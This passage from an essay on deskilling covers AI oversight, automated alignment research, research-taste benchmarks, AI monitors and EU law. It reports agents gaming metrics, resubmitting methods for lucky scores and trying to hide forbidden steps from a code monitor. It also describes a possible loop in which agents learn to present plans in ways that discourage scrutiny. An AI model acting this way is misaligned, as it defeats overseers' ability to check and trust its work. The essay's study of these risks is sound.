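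The accounting firm met neither condition. The accountants were still responsible for the reports, and the firm later took the software away. The managers who made that decision didn't know what the software did, so they couldn't have judged whether the skill was obsolete.

A stronger reply is that people with AI may do better overall even if they get worse without it. Numerous trials have found that AI helps endoscopists detect more adenomas, as The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* notes. Whether patients benefit on balance then depends on how often the AI is available. Let *a* be the detection rate with AI and *s* the share of examinations that use it. Taking the Polish figures at face value, the overall rate is higher than before AI if

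s × a + (1 − s) × 22.4 > 28.4

If doctors found adenomas in 34.4 percent of examinations with AI, they would need to use it in more than half of all examinations. At a detection rate of 30.4 percent, they would need it in more than three-quarters.

This calculation assumes that *a* stays the same. Doctors in the trials mostly learned to find adenomas without AI, and their own skill may account for some of what they found with it. If later doctors never acquire that skill, or if experienced ones stop looking for what the AI misses, the assisted rate could fall too. To test this, trials would have to follow doctors for years and include some who trained with AI.

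### Practicing without the tool

People can also keep a skill by practicing it deliberately. Airlines have pilots regularly rehearse emergencies in simulators, and American pilots generally can't carry passengers unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators run the process by hand briefly during every shift or, if that was impossible, giving them a simulator. A crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to practice fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practice general problem-solving.

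Practice without AI has to include feedback if it is to preserve skill. The Polish endoscopists kept doing examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI was the cause, unassisted work alone didn't protect them. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so has little chance to learn from it. Recorded examinations with known adenomas would show doctors what they had missed. They would also help distinguish lost skill from unused skill, since a doctor who does well on the recordings but poorly in ordinary work probably still has the skill.

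Accountants could practice by calculating one client's figures by hand every few months and comparing them with the software's. They would learn something from a mismatch or find an error in the software. Beginners have no skill to maintain, so they need a different arrangement. They could learn a task without AI before using it, or use AI mainly for explanations. Software might also help by giving feedback that prompts them to reflect on their own thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such feedback makes people hand less of their thinking over to an AI assistant.

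Practice takes time, and nobody sees its benefits while the tool works. The accounting firm had a training program but let people ignore it because nothing was going wrong. A hospital or accounting firm under pressure to save money will be tempted to let staff skip practice unless a regulator or professional body requires it, as aviation regulators do.

Workers may want hands-on practice more than their employers do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

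## Research judgment at AI companies and the oversight of AI

Bainbridge's plant operators needed their skill to catch a computer's mistakes. At AI companies, that job falls partly to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI models behave as intended and how to tell when they don't. Some now give parts of their work to AI agents. The agents do very well on tasks where a test can measure success, but much worse at judging which research is worth doing.

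### Fixing faults that a benchmark can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in small, publicly available models. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper. An AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to build on.

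The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another, the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent. If it closes none of the gap on one of them, the mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing only the behavior that one benchmark tested.

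| Fault | What the model did wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Stated falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in a document | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group affect what it wrote | 60% |
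| Privacy violation | Revealed personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that its source didn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten faults, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on larger models.

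For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They contributed ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each. Chen and colleagues don't consider this comparison fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

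People still set the standard, because they had chosen or built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work toward if a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The benchmarks are also just stand-ins for behavior in real use. A method may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

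Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a trial closer to what the company might eventually want. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Both figures come from an automated audit of the same ten faults, so they don't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in other respects.

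### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers call the ability to pick good problems, design experiments and interpret the results "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested all of these skills except picking problems. It used eight tasks from AI development, such as selecting training data, with a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Models and human experts described their experiments in words, and the same coding agent carried them out for both, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the results.

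The 24 experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed / GPU hours the model needed

with both figures measured at the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

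Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only about every 14.6 months. The models' speed at reaching a good result has therefore improved much more than the quality of their final results.

The experts also remained better at telling whether a result was more than random variation. Those with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical attempts, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

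Every task came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts the models were compared with could see their scores. Still, the result suggests that models use computing time much less efficiently when they have to work out for themselves what counts as progress.

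### Judging a safety proposal

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a kind of judgment that has no objective score. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals on AI safety and asked ten safety researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. The researchers first rated alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and rated one proposal at least two points above the other.

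Other researchers' ratings matched these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, and every other model scored within that range.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang reports that two models scored near chance and Astra below it. Unless that was bad luck, Astra tends to prefer the proposals that experts reject, which is worse than choosing at random. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a similar impression from ordinary use. He finds Astra excellent at extremely hard problems and good at pleasing an AI grader, but poor at working out what the user wanted.

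Part of the models' trouble with TASTE may be easy to fix. Each proposal answered a question, and models focused on how well it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 was already 69 percent accurate, and they think future models could close the gap with researchers.

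They also warn that 92 pairs, drawn from only 50 proposals, are too few to rank models reliably, and that ten researchers may not represent the field.

### Why a score makes such a difference

An agent with a reliable score doesn't need good judgment on any single attempt. Suppose each method it tries has a 2 percent chance of working. After 150 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

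1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The score shows which method worked. Without it, someone has to choose among 150 methods by judgment, and a random choice still has only a 2 percent chance of being right. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an earlier experiment on using weak models to train stronger ones, nine agents spent 800 hours searching with a score. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers, for about $18,000.

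Experts' judgment is also a less certain target than a score. Before discussion, the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Some had misread a proposal, but others disagreed about whether a technique would work or how much novelty should count. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers then agree with probability

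p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53 percent implies that *p* is about 0.62. The final benchmark's 77 percent agreement implies that *p* is about 0.87, so even a perfect judge would match the chosen answers only about 87 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore compares models with experts on pairs where the experts were unusually sure of themselves.

AI systems may still be able to learn such judgment from records of past decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on sorting management research ideas into four levels of quality. Eleven leading models averaged 31 percent accuracy, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. But models trained further on journals' past decisions outperformed both the leading models and human experts. Like the support assistant that learned from top agents' chats, these models learned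 a standard that nobody had written down. But because the standard was the editors', the models would rate a good idea as bad if editors habitually reject ideas like it.

Safety research has far fewer recorded decisions to learn from, and nobody yet knows whether some of the old ones were right. Developers may hope that practice on measurable problems will improve models' judgment on problems that can't be measured, but it is uncertain how well such taste will carry over, according to a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. They found a similar split within research planning, with models matching researchers on broad directions but falling far behind on concrete approaches.

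Weak judgment could be dangerous if companies use agents to build a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a new model is safe, and then let that model help with the safety case for the next one. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such a case could be catastrophically misleading even if no agent deliberately sabotages the research, because it's enough for an agent to make errors that reviewers can't recognize.

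### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Reviewers might also become worse at recognizing errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must pursue their own goal while following the agent's plans, tools and messages, which appear faster than anyone can read them. The agent keeps asking for permission, and users start to grant it without looking closely. As users do less of the work themselves, they also know less about what they are approving.

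Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's operators didn't face. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so an approval may teach the agent what to do next time. In an invented example, a tired reviewer approves 30 of 100 faulty plans when the agent presents them in full, but 80 of 100 when it presents them as smooth summaries. If training treats approval as success, it pushes the agent toward summaries, although the plans are just as faulty. Reviewers then see less of the information they need to find the faults, and approve more faulty plans.

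The evidence is stronger for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more than a person can follow closely | Research on automation and reports from software developers |
| Reviewers start approving with less thought | Studies in which developers trusted an agent's plan, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests |
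| Long use of AI weakens the skills that reviewing requires | Mixed, because many studies can't separate lost skill from unused skill |
| Careless approvals influence training | Plausible, since developers train on human feedback and track users' approvals |
| Training then favors output that discourages scrutiny | Inferred, partly from research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them |

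Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". It would also be weaker if developers relied more on feedback from other AI models, as many now do. Mitchell and colleagues mention this trend, but conclude that it will give people even less chance to correct a model through training.

Their paper also answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Reviewers could learn to ignore harmless requests and concentrate on the few that matter, and some of the paper's proposals would help them do so.

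One proposal is to have reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and another is to plant known errors in the agent's work. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 planted errors probably catches about 60 percent of similar real ones. Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. They admit that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance. A reviewer who is afraid of being judged this way may search hard for planted errors and neglect everything else.

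Knowing a task well is not always enough to oversee an AI agent doing it. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team has begun analyzing its agents' logs. In one run, an agent spent part of its time gaming the metric. The researcher in charge knew the task well but didn't notice, and the team found out only from the logs.

### The case for AI-assisted oversight

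AI systems add to reviewers' workload, but they could also help reviewers do their job better. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that agents could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate research.

Both studies of AI researchers already used this kind of help. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every run for scores obtained by breaking the rules, and people then examined only the submissions it flagged. Chen and colleagues used a similar monitor on 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In a few, it had tried to disguise a forbidden step from the monitor that approved the code. Chen and colleagues did not report a cheating attempt as the method for any fault.

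Without an AI monitor, few teams could review so many transcripts. But people who check only the flagged cases never see the ones the monitor missed. The monitor and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study both ran on Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

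Machine-checked proofs depend less on anyone's judgment because a program tests whether each step follows from the ones before. A reviewer doesn't need a mathematician's experience to trust the steps. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. A person still has to judge whether the proved statement is the one that matters. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size. Nobody has a comparable formal statement of what it means for a model to be honest.

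Researchers can also look inside the model instead of judging its output. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers are getting better at translating a model's internal activity into text, and that the company already bases some of its monitors on such tools. These translations could reveal a motive that the model leaves out of its explanation. But the team says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, and reviewers need another way to check whether a translation is accurate.

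These methods work best when people can still judge part of the work unaided. Someone has to decide whether the auditor's flags are correct, choose the statement to prove, and notice when a translation makes no sense.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to trust the system too much, interpret its output, and override or reverse it.

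These duties were due to start in August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 26 of the Act requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. An overseer who has lost the relevant skill arguably no longer qualifies, so an employer might have to act. But neither article requires employers to test overseers without the system or give them time to practice, as aviation regulators require for pilots. An employer could train its staff once and find out years later that they can no longer do the work.

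Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. They want organizations to assign oversight deliberately and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also distinguish an overseer who corrects a single output from a developer who notices a pattern over weeks and retrains the system. An overseer in a hospital or bank usually can't retrain the system, so the same error may recur the next day unless the developer acts on the overseer's report.

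Article 14 would not cover most of the research described here, because AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An alignment researcher who approves an agent's experiments therefore has no such legal protection against a workload too heavy for careful review.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

People outside a company can check its judgment, but the company controls the evidence they need. In October 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

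METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reviewer with only the published report could not have discovered this. METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will weaken as models become more capable, so later reviewers will need better evidence about the safeguards themselves.
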